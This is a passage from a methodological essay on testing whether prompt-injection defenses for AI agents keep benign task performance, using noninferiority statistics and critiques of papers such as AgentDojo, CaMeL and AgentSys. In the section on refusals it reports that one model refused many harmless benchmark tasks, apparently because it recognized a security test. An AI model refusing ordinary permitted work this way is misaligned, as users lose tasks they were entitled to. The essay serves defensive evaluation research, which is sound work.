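Some sequential methods allow a test after every task with no fixed schedule. In Kotawala's analysis of a 12,032-question benchmark, this flexibility raised the number of questions needed to detect a difference by a factor of 2.15. For most defense evaluations, one or two scheduled tests are a better choice. Adding tasks after an inconclusive result is also a form of sequential testing, so the plan should specify in advance whether this is allowed.

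If none of these options is practical, the evaluator can still **report an inconclusive result**, giving the difference, its interval and the number of tasks a conclusive test would have needed. Suppose the agents in the 600-task example pass the same number of tasks and disagree on 60. The interval's lower bound is then about −2.1 points, so the evaluation rules out a loss of three points but not a loss of two.

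## Claims across several models, task groups and defenses

If an evaluator tests a defense with four models, "the defense preserves benign utility" could mean that it does so with every model, with at least one, or on average. Each reading needs its own analysis, and the same data can support one but not another. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) reports security gains "without utility costs", but its evidence includes ratings that rise for most but not all combinations of model and firewall, which doesn't help a developer who uses one of the other combinations.

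### Every model, at least one, or the average

To claim noninferiority with every model, the evaluator tests each model at the usual 5% level and makes the claim only if all the tests pass. This needs no correction for multiple tests. If the claim is false, the defense reduces performance by at least the margin with some model. The test for that model has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all the tests pass is also at most 5%. *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (2021) uses the same argument to compare one medical treatment with several others.

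Requiring every test to pass lowers the power of the overall claim. Four independent tests with 80% power each all pass only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Restoring 80% power for the whole claim takes about 94.6% power per test. With a five-point margin and 10% discordance, that raises the number of tasks needed per test from 247 to about 423. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calls it unacceptable to compensate by relaxing each test's significance level to 6% or 7%.

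A claim that the defense passes with at least one model has the opposite problem, because each model is another chance to pass by luck. If the defense reduces performance by exactly the margin with all four models, at least one of four independent tests at the 5% level will pass 19% of the time. To correct for this with Holm's procedure, the evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5%/4 = 1.25%, the next with 5%/3, then 5%/2 and 5%, and stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, two models pass, whereas three would pass without the correction. Holm's procedure also identifies which models passed, so it suits claims that name them. A reader who cared about only one model from the start can use that model's uncorrected result.

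For a claim about the average, the evaluator averages the differences across models on each task and runs a single test. This test has the most statistical power, but a gain with one model can offset a loss with another, and anyone who deploys the second model would still see the loss.

### A retail loss behind a small average

Groups of tasks can hide losses in the same way. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks each tool call against a formal version of a company's policy before the call runs. If it blocks a call, it tells the agent which rule the call broke. They ran each of 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench on five Qwen models, once with the program and once without it. The table shows the average success rates.

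| Task group | Tasks | Without LEANGUARD | With LEANGUARD | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 73.9% | 66.0% | −7.9 |
| Airline | 50 | 68.8% | 71.2% | +2.4 |
| Telecom | 114 | 73.3% | 75.8% | +2.5 |
| All | 278 | 72.7% | 70.9% | −1.8 |

The paper says that task success "does not change significantly" (p = 0.21). That p-value implies a standard error of about 1.4 points and a lower bound of about −4 points, so the average would meet a five-point margin. The true bound may be somewhat lower because the 1,390 comparisons cover only 278 tasks.

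In retail, however, success fell with all five models, by between 1.7 and 13.2 points. When Sankar and colleagues ran one of the models four times on the benchmark's official test split, retail success fell by 11.9 points. A rule that lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, may have contributed. A shop should therefore not rely on the average. Readers can see the drop in retail only because the paper includes the breakdown in an appendix.

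The results by model show how much the wording of a claim matters. The differences ranged from +4.4 points with Qwen3.5-2B to −6.5 with Qwen3.8-27B. Their standard errors depend on how often the defended and undefended agents get different results on the same task. Two versions of LEANGUARD, one with the explanations and one without, gave different results with Qwen3.8-27B on 73 of the 278 tasks, a discordance rate of 26%. On 51 of those 73, neither version had blocked anything, so the results differed by chance alone. If the defended and undefended agents disagree about as often, the standard error of the difference for one model is about 3.1 points. With a five-point margin, the results for the three claims are then as follows.

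| Claim | Requirement | Rough result |
|---|---|---|
| Noninferior with every model | All five tests pass at 5% | Not shown: only Qwen3.5-2B passes |
| Noninferior with at least one model | Smallest p-value is below 1% | Shown, for Qwen3.5-2B |
| Noninferior on average | One test passes at 5% | Shown |

With this much noise, the differences between the models' results could be mostly chance, but that doesn't justify calling the defense harmless with each model.

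### Task groups named in advance

Medical trials often combine several outcomes, such as heart attack, stroke and death, into one. The FDA warns that the combined result can look favorable even if the treatment makes the most important outcome worse, and asks researchers to report each component. Agent evaluators should likewise report the number of tasks, models and runs, and the losses and gains in each group.

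However, most groups are too small to judge separately. With 10% discordance and one run per task, the 16 tasks in AgentDojo's banking suite support a margin of roughly 20 points. Even if the agents had identical results on all 16, Tango's lower bound would be −14.5 points. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) focuses on this suite, which may have enough tasks to demonstrate an attack but has too few to show that a defense preserves utility.

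It is better to name in advance the one or two task groups where the defense is likely to do harm, and to write more tasks for them. The way the defense works usually suggests which groups to choose. For example, the task list from Ma and colleagues includes two AgentDojo requests to do everything on a to-do list that the agent finds on a web page. An agent whose defense makes it ignore instructions in web pages would probably fail both. This would lower the score over all 97 tasks by only 2.1 points, but it could be a serious problem for someone who delegates work through such lists. The claim then becomes "noninferior overall and on delegated lists", and the defense has to pass both tests.

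The report can include the remaining groups without a verdict. If an evaluator tests ten groups for harm at the 5% level, a harmless defense will appear harmful in at least one of them about 40% of the time. A surprising loss in one group is therefore a reason to run more tasks of that kind before drawing a conclusion.

### Lower attack success and preserved utility together

The usual claim that a defense lowers attack success and preserves utility requires both tests to pass. Each is run at the 5% level, again with no correction for multiple testing. If the tests are independent, both pass 64% of the time when each has 80% power, and 81% of the time when each has 90% power. A good defense often reduces attack success so much that the security test is nearly certain to pass, so the evaluator can focus on giving the utility test enough power.

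The significance level needs adjusting when a claim requires improvement on at least one of several outcomes, rather than on all of them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) make this adjustment in *A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority* for drugs that should be better on at least one outcome and noninferior on the others. An evaluator who measures several kinds of attack and plans to claim success if any one of them becomes rarer faces the same issue, and can avoid it by naming one primary attack measure beforehand.

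Both results must also come from the same configuration of the defense. Sankar and colleagues measured attack success on DTap, a set of simulated applications for testing agents' security. The agent in those tests had permission to read records but not to change them.

| DTap area | Benign success, before and after | Direct attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
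| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| All areas | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

The figures support both halves of the claim for telecom tasks, which rarely involve changing a record. In travel, however, the agent could no longer book anything for either the user or an attacker. The 1.8-point loss on τ²-bench comes from a different set-up, in which the agent could change records once the customer had confirmed. No single configuration produced both that loss and the 52-point fall in attack success, so it would be wrong to combine them. Sankar and colleagues say that the read-only set-up overstates the protection that a more permissive policy would give.

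### Choosing a defense on the tasks that test it

Developers usually try several versions of a defense before settling on one. If they use the same tasks to choose the version and to test it, the result is biased in that version's favor, because it was chosen partly for its luck on those tasks.

Suppose a developer tests five versions of a defense, each of which truly lowers benign performance by five points. The test uses 300 tasks and a five-point margin, and the defended and undefended runs have different outcomes on about 9% of tasks. A version chosen beforehand would wrongly pass 5% of the time. The best-looking of the five would pass about 17% of the time, and its measured drop would average only 3.6 points. These figures assume that all five versions are compared with the same set of undefended runs, which contributes half of the noise. If the comparisons were independent, the best-looking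 version would pass 23% of the time.

Tuning a detector's threshold has the same effect, except that the developer may try hundreds of values. Liu (2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*) compared 15 detectors at thresholds that flag 1% of harmless tool outputs, and set each threshold on the same outputs used for the comparison. Liu acknowledges that this "favors the detectors". One of the AgentDojo sets has 585 harmless outputs, so fewer than six of them determine the threshold. Meta's model card for Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M compares detectors by how well they prevent AgentDojo attacks at a 3% reduction in utility. The 3% is a condition of the comparison, so it doesn't show that the detector will reduce utility by 3% on other work.

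A defense's effect on benign tasks can differ a lot between benchmarks. At its default threshold, the detector PIGuard flagged at least one harmless output in 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks but only 20.9% of τ-bench tasks. Liu found that detectors that raised many false alarms on one benchmark tended to do so on the other, so a first benchmark is useful for ruling out the worst candidates but much less useful for predicting the exact performance loss on another.

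The remedy is to tune a defense on some tasks and test it on others. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) picks each detector's threshold on a validation set and keeps it fixed for every test set. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes refining a guardrail's allowlist on one third of a benchmark and testing it on the second third, where accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1%. The developers then used the errors on the second third to revise the allowlist again and tested the new version on the last third, where it scored 96.7%. They needed new data because tasks that have guided a revision can't provide an unbiased test of it. Automated tuning also requires separate test tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) warns that with a large enough search budget, an optimizer can find a version that scores better on a fixed set of tasks but worse on others.

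Tasks that share a template should stay on the same side of the split, or the held-out tasks will be near copies of the ones used for tuning. Even a clean split tests a defense only on the kind of data that was split. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) above 0.98 on held-out data that still blocked about a third of a set of harmless security-related prompts from public sources.

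If there are too few tasks to split, the evaluator can apply Holm's procedure to all the versions. With five versions, the best one has to pass at the 1% level. This works only if the evaluator fixed the list of versions beforehand and counts all of them, including those that looked bad early on. For margins and task groups chosen from the data, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) similarly recommend, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, splitting either the data or the permitted error rate between the choice and the test.

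### Small losses that add up

If developers test each new version of a defense only against the previous one, with a three-point margin, four successive versions can all pass while performance on benign tasks falls by up to 12 points in total. Medical researchers call this biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about stents and artificial valves when manufacturers test each generation only against earlier ones.

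A total loss of 12 points is unlikely to arise by chance alone, since a version that loses the full three points passes only 5% of the time. Smaller losses are the more realistic danger, and they are more likely to pass on larger benchmarks. With a three-point margin and 10% discordance, a version that loses 1.5 points passes about 34% of the time on 687 tasks but 80% of the time on 2,750. On the larger benchmark, four such versions in a row would all pass 41% of the time, and the agent would have lost six points. Each test would still have been correct, because each step lowered performance by less than three points.

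More precise testing of each step therefore doesn't help. The evaluator needs to compare against a fixed reference, the agent with no defense, and set a margin for the total loss. If that margin is five points and the current defenses lower performance by three, a new defense that lowers it by another three should fail, even though a loss that small might pass easily against the previous version. Running the undefended agent as a third arm increases the cost of a two-agent comparison by about half.

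Most noninferiority drug trials have no placebo group to use as such a reference. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo trials. But *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* points out that a drug's advantage over placebo may have shrunk since those trials.

An agent's undefended score goes out of date whenever the model changes, so the evaluator has to rerun the undefended agent on the current model. Suppose the undefended agent completed 70% of tasks with last year's model, and this year's model completes 86% without the defenses and 76% with them. The defenses lower the current completion rate by ten percentage points, but comparing the defended agent with last year's undefended score would show a six-point gain.

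## How agent-security papers report utility loss

Papers on prompt-injection defenses usually give benign utility as two percentages, one without the defense and one with it, followed by a word such as "preserved" or "close". This section covers the original AgentDojo paper and ten papers on defenses. Four of the ten reuse AgentDojo's tasks, which makes their figures easy to compare. The other six were chosen because they report more than bare percentages, such as an interval, a test or a margin. This selection can't show how common any of these practices is in the field.

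The four papers that reuse AgentDojo's tasks cover different kinds of defense. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps tool outputs out of the main agent's memory by having separate worker agents read them and pass back only short structured values. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) holds back an agent's doubtful actions until a second model has judged them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to teams of agents. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program. PIPETTE (He and colleagues) trains the model on a wide variety of attacks.

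The table shows how these four papers and three others measured benign utility and described the result.

| Paper | Benign tasks | Runs per task | Analysis of utility | Description of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues (AgentDojo) | 97 | unclear | an interval for each agent | detector "significantly degrades utility" |
| Wen and colleagues (AgentSys) | 97 | apparently 1 | none | "slightly improving" |
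| He and colleagues (PIPETTE) | 97 | 1 | none | "preserves" |
| Hempel and colleagues (Kairos) | 97 | 1 | none | "at the level of the undefended agent" |
| *Can CaMeLs Talk?* | 112 and 97 | apparently 1 | an interval for each agent | "modest additional utility cost" |
| Sankar and colleagues (LEANGUARD) | 278 | 1 with each of five models | significance test, p = 0.21 | "does not change significantly" |
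| Cheung and colleagues (*Illusion*) | 300 questions | 10 | noninferiority test, five-point margin | noninferior in 16 of 18 settings |

Only Cheung and colleagues compared the utility loss with a margin for acceptable loss. None of the four papers that reuse AgentDojo's tasks reports how many tasks the agent completed only without the defense and how many only with it, so readers can see just the totals.

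Debenedetti and colleagues released every model output and conversation, so anyone can compare their agents task by task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* comes with code and evaluation scripts, Wen and colleagues link to their code, and He and colleagues promise to release theirs on publication. Code helps others repeat an experiment, but a rerun produces new losses and gains and can't recover the ones behind the published percentages.

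### AgentDojo's original format

The AgentDojo paper gives a 95% interval for each agent's benign utility, which most later papers do not. But the intervals are too narrow. For GPT-4o, the paper reports 69.00% ± 3.61 points, while the usual formula gives about ± 9.2 points for 97 tasks.

The published figure fits 629 cases, the number of attack tests in the benchmark, and so do the scores. Claude 3 Opus has a benign utility of 66.61%, which is 419 out of 629, but no whole number of tasks out of 97 gives that percentage. Debenedetti and colleagues apparently counted each user task once for every attack in its suite. A banking task would then count nine times and a Slack task five times, even though no attack was present. This is a variant of the mistake of treating repeated runs as separate tasks.

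None of this changes the paper's main finding on utility, because the detector's 27.5-point loss is far outside even the corrected interval, but it would matter for a defense that appeared to lose four points.

### How to read a bare pair of percentages

He et al. report that Qwen3.6-27B completed 93.81% of AgentDojo's tasks without PIPETTE and 92.78% with it, while GPT-OSS-20B completed 50.52% and 49.48%. Each agent ran each task once at temperature zero, so these percentages correspond to 91 and 90 of 97 tasks for Qwen3.6-27B, and 49 and 48 for GPT-OSS-20B. Each model completed one fewer task with PIPETTE, but the largest real loss consistent with these results differs greatly between the two models.

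The totals limit how many tasks can be discordant. Gains can only come from tasks the undefended agent failed, and each model passed one fewer task with PIPETTE, so each had one more loss than gains. Qwen3.6-27B failed six tasks without PIPETTE, so it had at most six gains and seven losses. GPT-OSS-20B failed 48, so it had at most 48 gains and 49 losses. Either model could have had as few as one loss and no gains.

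Applying Tango's method to each extreme gives a range for the lower bound at the 5% level:

| Tasks passed, without and with PIPETTE | Fewest discordant tasks | Lower bound, in points | Most discordant tasks | Lower bound, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 and 90 of 97 | 1 loss | −4.5 | 7 losses, 6 gains | −7.6 |
| 49 and 48 of 97 | 1 loss | −4.5 | 49 losses, 48 gains | −17.5 |

The worst case for GPT-OSS-20B is unrealistic because the defended agent would have to fail every task the undefended agent passed and pass every task the undefended agent failed. But an agent that passes about half its tasks probably passes many of them only some of the time, so some losses and gains are likely. With 10 losses and 9 gains, the bound would be −8.7 points. The published figures therefore don't show whether PIPETTE keeps the loss within five points for either model. They do show whether it keeps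 the loss within eight points for Qwen3.6-27B, but not for GPT-OSS-20B.

The same calculation applies when the defended agent scores higher. With PIPETTE, Qwen3-4B passed 63 tasks instead of 60. If the two agents disagreed as often as those totals allow, the lower bound would be about −11 points. That is again an extreme case, but it shows that a higher score alone does not rule out a meaningful loss.

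Without a margin, a paper can also describe the same difference in opposite ways. In their main results, He and colleagues write that PIPETTE "preserves" benign utility when Qwen3.6-27B passes one task fewer with the defense. In a later experiment on Qwen3-4B, they removed one part of the training, and the agent passed 59 tasks, compared with 60 for the undefended agent. They write that benign utility "still trails the base policy" and credit the removed part with closing the gap. Both one-task differences could easily be chance.

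PIPETTE reports attack success and utility under attack on its second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, but not benign utility. Only its AgentDojo results therefore support its claim about benign tasks.

### An improvement that depends on the weights

Wen and colleagues report that AgentSys raises GPT-4o-mini's benign utility from 63.54% to 64.36%. Each percentage is an unweighted average of four suite scores, so the workspace suite, with 40 of the 97 tasks, counts only as much as the banking suite, with 16.

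The paper's appendix gives the score for each suite, and every score corresponds to a whole number of completed tasks. These task counts add up to 66 without AgentSys and 64 with it, so the overall score falls by 2.1 points instead of rising slightly. The table gives the results of the same calculation for all six models in the paper.

| Model | Passed without AgentSys, of 97 | Passed with AgentSys, of 97 | Difference by task, in points | Difference by suite average, in points |
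|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66 | 64 | −2.1 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 73 | +6.2 | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 72 | −10.3 | −9.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86 | 79 | −7.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 69 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 21 | −17.5 | −11.8 |

Weighting suites equally is defensible if a user does as much banking as office work. But most of the utility loss with Claude is in the workspace suite, where the agent went from completing 38 tasks to 29, and equal weighting makes that loss look much smaller. The evaluator should choose both the weights and the margin before the runs.

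The choice of model matters even more than the weights. AgentSys claims in its abstract to improve on "undefended baselines", but that claim is based on GPT-4o-mini, the model in its main experiments. Across all six models, average utility over the suites rose for two and fell for four, with one falling about ten points and another about twelve.

Suite scores also give a minimum number of discordant tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys had a net loss of one task in banking and six in workspace, and a net gain of two in Slack and three in travel. If each task ran once, at least seven tasks were lost and five gained. Even with no other discordant tasks, Tango's lower bound on the change in utility is −8.5 points, so the data behind the "slightly improving" claim would fail a five-point margin regardless of how the remaining tasks turned out.

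Kairos's figures don't allow this calculation. Hempel and colleagues give GPT-4.1's benign utility on AgentDojo as 82.7% without Kairos and 85.1% with it. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 97 tasks, so both are probably suite averages as well, but the paper's main table doesn't break them down by suite.

On AgentDyn, Hempel and colleagues report that Kairos scored 51.7% (31 of 60 tasks), compared with 53.3% (32 tasks) for the undefended agent. They took the undefended agent's score from the AgentDyn paper, as they acknowledge, so the two agents may have differed in their prompts, test harness or model version as well as in the defense. The one-task difference is therefore weaker evidence of the defense's effect than it would be if the same team had run both agents side by side.

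### Overlapping intervals

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* compares three setups for teams of agents: no CaMeL, CaMeL within each agent, and multi-CaMeL, which also controls messages between agents. The comparison between the last two matters most because multi-CaMeL is the paper's contribution. One of the benchmarks, AssetOpsBench, has 112 usable tasks about industrial equipment. On this benchmark, the paper calls the difference between the two forms of CaMeL small and notes that their 95% intervals overlap for every model.

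For GPT-4.1, CaMeL within each agent scored 64.3% ± 8.9 points and multi-CaMeL scored 48.2% ± 9.3. Multi-CaMeL's score is 16.1 points, or 18 tasks, lower, and this difference is statistically significant even though the two scores' intervals overlap. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 3 to 29 points, and the ordinary significance test gives p = 0.014. Comparing the results task by task would probably make the evidence stronger.

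Overlap between confidence intervals is a poor test of significance because it adds the two margins of error together. Two intervals of ± 9 points overlap until the scores are 18 points apart. But independent errors partly cancel, so the margin of error for the difference is about 9 × √2, or 13 points. A difference between 13 and 18 points is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. On the paper's other benchmark, a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the drops for GPT-4.1 (13.4 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (15.5 points) are also significant despite overlapping intervals.

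Averaging across models also understates the drop on AssetOpsBench. The average drop is only 3.2 points, partly because the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored 6.3 points higher with multi-CaMeL.

*EvoSafeHarness* also relies on overlapping intervals, with 30 benign tasks for each combination it compares, and treats the differences as sampling noise. They may well be noise, but the 95% interval for an agent that passes 80% of 30 tasks is about ±14 points, so the intervals would still overlap if the agent dropped from 24 passes to 18. If outcomes with and without the defense differ on 10% of tasks, 30 tasks can support a margin of about 14 points, which is too wide to claim that utility is unchanged.

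### Leaving out refusals

Claude Fable 5 often refused AgentDojo tasks in the multi-agent experiments, even when there was no attack. The researchers suspect that it recognized the benchmark as a security test and became cautious. They therefore report its scores both for all 97 tasks and for the 45 tasks without refusals.

| Tasks | Passed without CaMeL | Passed with multi-CaMeL | Difference, in points |
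|---|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 67 | 51 | −16.5 |
| The 45 without refusals | 41 | 38 | −6.7 |
| The 52 left out | 26 | 13 | −25.0 |

The last row follows from the other two. The undefended agent completed 26 of the 52 excluded tasks, so it can't have refused all of them. Many of the refusals must have come from the agents running CaMeL. Excluding those tasks reduces multi-CaMeL's net loss from 16 tasks to 3.

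The explanation about the benchmark may still be right, and the loss would then be smaller in real use. But a refusal is a failed task for the user, and the defense may have made refusals more likely, so the first row is the benign utility result and the second is a useful extra analysis. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deserves credit for reporting both rows, because readers need both to make this calculation.

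### One defense, many losses

CaMeL's reported cost varies enormously from paper to paper. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it, reports that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Later papers reran it as a baseline:

| Evaluation | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Difference, in points |
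|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | | 84% | 77% | −7 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% | 41.2% | +1.0 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 61.9% | 57.7% | −4.1 |
| *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL within each agent | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | −13.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | −33.6 |
| *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL within each agent | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | −40.3 |
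| Hempel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | −44.7 |

Chance can't explain a range this wide. One likely cause is the information CaMeL gets about its tools. CaMeL has to write code to process a tool's output without having seen any, so it needs to know the format beforehand. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave the format out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of the output formats to reach reasonable utility, and notes that the original evaluation added them too. Wen and colleagues say they reproduced CaMeL from its published code. If their rerun used the standard descriptions, the missing formats could account for much of the loss.

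Security policies may also cause some of the loss. Hempel and colleagues enforced CaMeL's policies with no human available to approve a blocked action, so a blocked step could end the task. A deployed assistant might ask its user instead. But policies can't explain all of the loss, because *Can CaMeLs Talk?* used a trivial policy and still found a 40-point loss with GPT-4.1, although its agents worked in teams.

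The loss also depends on the model, because it has to anticipate what the tools will return when it writes its program. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the strongest models generally lost the least utility. That would fit the large loss with GPT-4o-mini, but not the results of He and colleagues, whose two small models lost almost nothing. They used CaMeL's default configuration, and their paper doesn't explain the difference. Logs for each task might show whether the failing agents wrote broken code, were blocked by a policy or needed a tool they had not anticipated when writing the program.

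The 7-point and 45-point figures each describe one configuration of CaMeL, so readers shouldn't treat either as its general utility loss until someone makes that comparison. Some caution is also sensible when a paper reports that its new defense preserves utility much better than the older defenses it reran, because researchers have usually spent months making their own system work on the benchmark and much less time on the baselines.

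### More informative reports

Some defense papers report enough for readers to judge a utility loss. *Language-Based Agent Control* gives Newcombe intervals for paired differences, so a reader can compare the lower end with any margin. Bhowmik's interval for the memory filter allows the same comparison.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* reports a 13-point drop on 24 tasks, with an interval and a p-value of 0.25. Those numbers are consistent with the defense losing three tasks and gaining none, for which McNemar's exact test gives 0.25. Reporting the drop and the interval keeps readers from mistaking the p-value for evidence that the defense is harmless. Tango's method gives a lower bound of −27.5 points for three losses in 24 tasks, so the experiment is too small to estimate the utility loss precisely.

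Research on model compression also leaves out details, so agent-security researchers are not unusually careless. None of the 16 equivalence claims in Singh's audit came with a margin stated in advance or with results from both models on each question. Researchers in both fields focus on a benefit, such as lower cost or fewer successful attacks, and give less attention to the claim that nothing else got worse.

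### When a bare percentage is enough

Some losses are so large that a formal test would add nothing. In the AgentSys experiments, an agent with the IsolateGPT defense completed 6.25% of benign tasks, compared with 63.54% for the undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues tested a strict version of Kairos that refuses every doubtful action, and benign utility fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. Both losses exceed any reasonable margin, so the percentages alone are enough to reject such a defense, provided that the experiment ran it correctly.

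Many papers are also exploratory. Researchers trying out a new way to train a model want to know whether it deserves more work, and 97 clean tasks will usually reveal a severe loss of utility. They don't need to set a margin for acceptable loss at that stage, but they do need to state what they observed and what they didn't test, for example: "With Qwen3.6-27B, the defended agent completed one task fewer out of 97. We did not test whether the loss is small enough to ignore."

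Cost is a weak reason to run the clean tasks only once, at least on AgentDojo. Debenedetti et al. estimated in 2024 that one pass through the 97 clean tasks cost about $4 with GPT-4o, and the 629 attack tests cost $35. At those prices, running the clean tasks five times with each of two agents would cost $40, though adding new tasks would cost more. For each defense on each model, He et al. did 2,100 runs with attacks (420 cases for each of five fixed attacks) but only 97 without. Four more passes through the clean tasks would have increased the total number of runs by less than a fifth.

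The excuse is more reasonable for long tasks on expensive models, or for defenses that require retraining. Even then, publishing the pass or fail result for each task takes almost no effort. For a 97-task benchmark, a 97-line file would let readers replace the ranges calculated above with an exact count.

### Five lines for a utility claim

Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard for compressed models. A version for prompt-injection defenses could look like this:

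1. **Claim:** the kind of work it covers, the margin, the reason for the margin and the date on which the evaluator fixed it.
2. **Experiment:** the number of tasks and runs, the versions of the model, benchmark and defense, and the treatment of refusals and blocked runs.
3. **Counts:** tasks that both agents passed, losses, gains and tasks that both failed. With repeated runs, each agent's success rate on every task replaces these counts.
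4. **Result:** the difference, its lower bound, the method and confidence level, and the verdict.
5. **Data:** a file with both agents' results for every task and run, under the same task names.

The first line prevents inconsistencies like the one in the PIPETTE results, where one missing task was described as both negligible and a shortfall. With the third line, readers don't have to guess about discordant tasks. A paper with several models or task groups needs the third and fourth lines for each one it makes a claim about.

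The verdict should also be clear from the wording. The following examples use a five-point margin, one run per task and Tango's 90% interval.

If the evaluation confirms noninferiority:

"The defended agent passed 316 of 400 tasks and the undefended agent passed 320. The defended agent failed 18 tasks that the undefended agent passed, and passed 14 that the undefended agent failed. The difference was −1.0 percentage points, with a lower bound of −3.4, so the defense meets the five-point margin we set before the runs. A loss of up to about three points remains possible."

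If the loss is larger than the margin:

"The defended agent passed 280 of 400 tasks and the undefended agent passed 320. The defended agent failed 52 tasks that the undefended agent passed, and passed 12 that the undefended agent failed. The difference in pass rate was −10.0 percentage points, with an interval from −13.3 to −6.9. The defense reduces benign utility by more than the five points we were prepared to accept."

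If the result is inconclusive:

"The defended agent passed 78 of 97 tasks and the undefended agent passed 80. The defended agent failed 8 tasks that the undefended agent passed, and passed 6 that the undefended agent failed. The difference was −2.1 percentage points, with an interval from −8.9 to +4.6, so we can't say whether the loss is smaller than five points. If the two agents disagreed on the same share of tasks, we would need about 360 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that a harmless defense loses less than five points."

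Many authors would shorten the last one to "utility is preserved (80.4% vs. 82.5%)".
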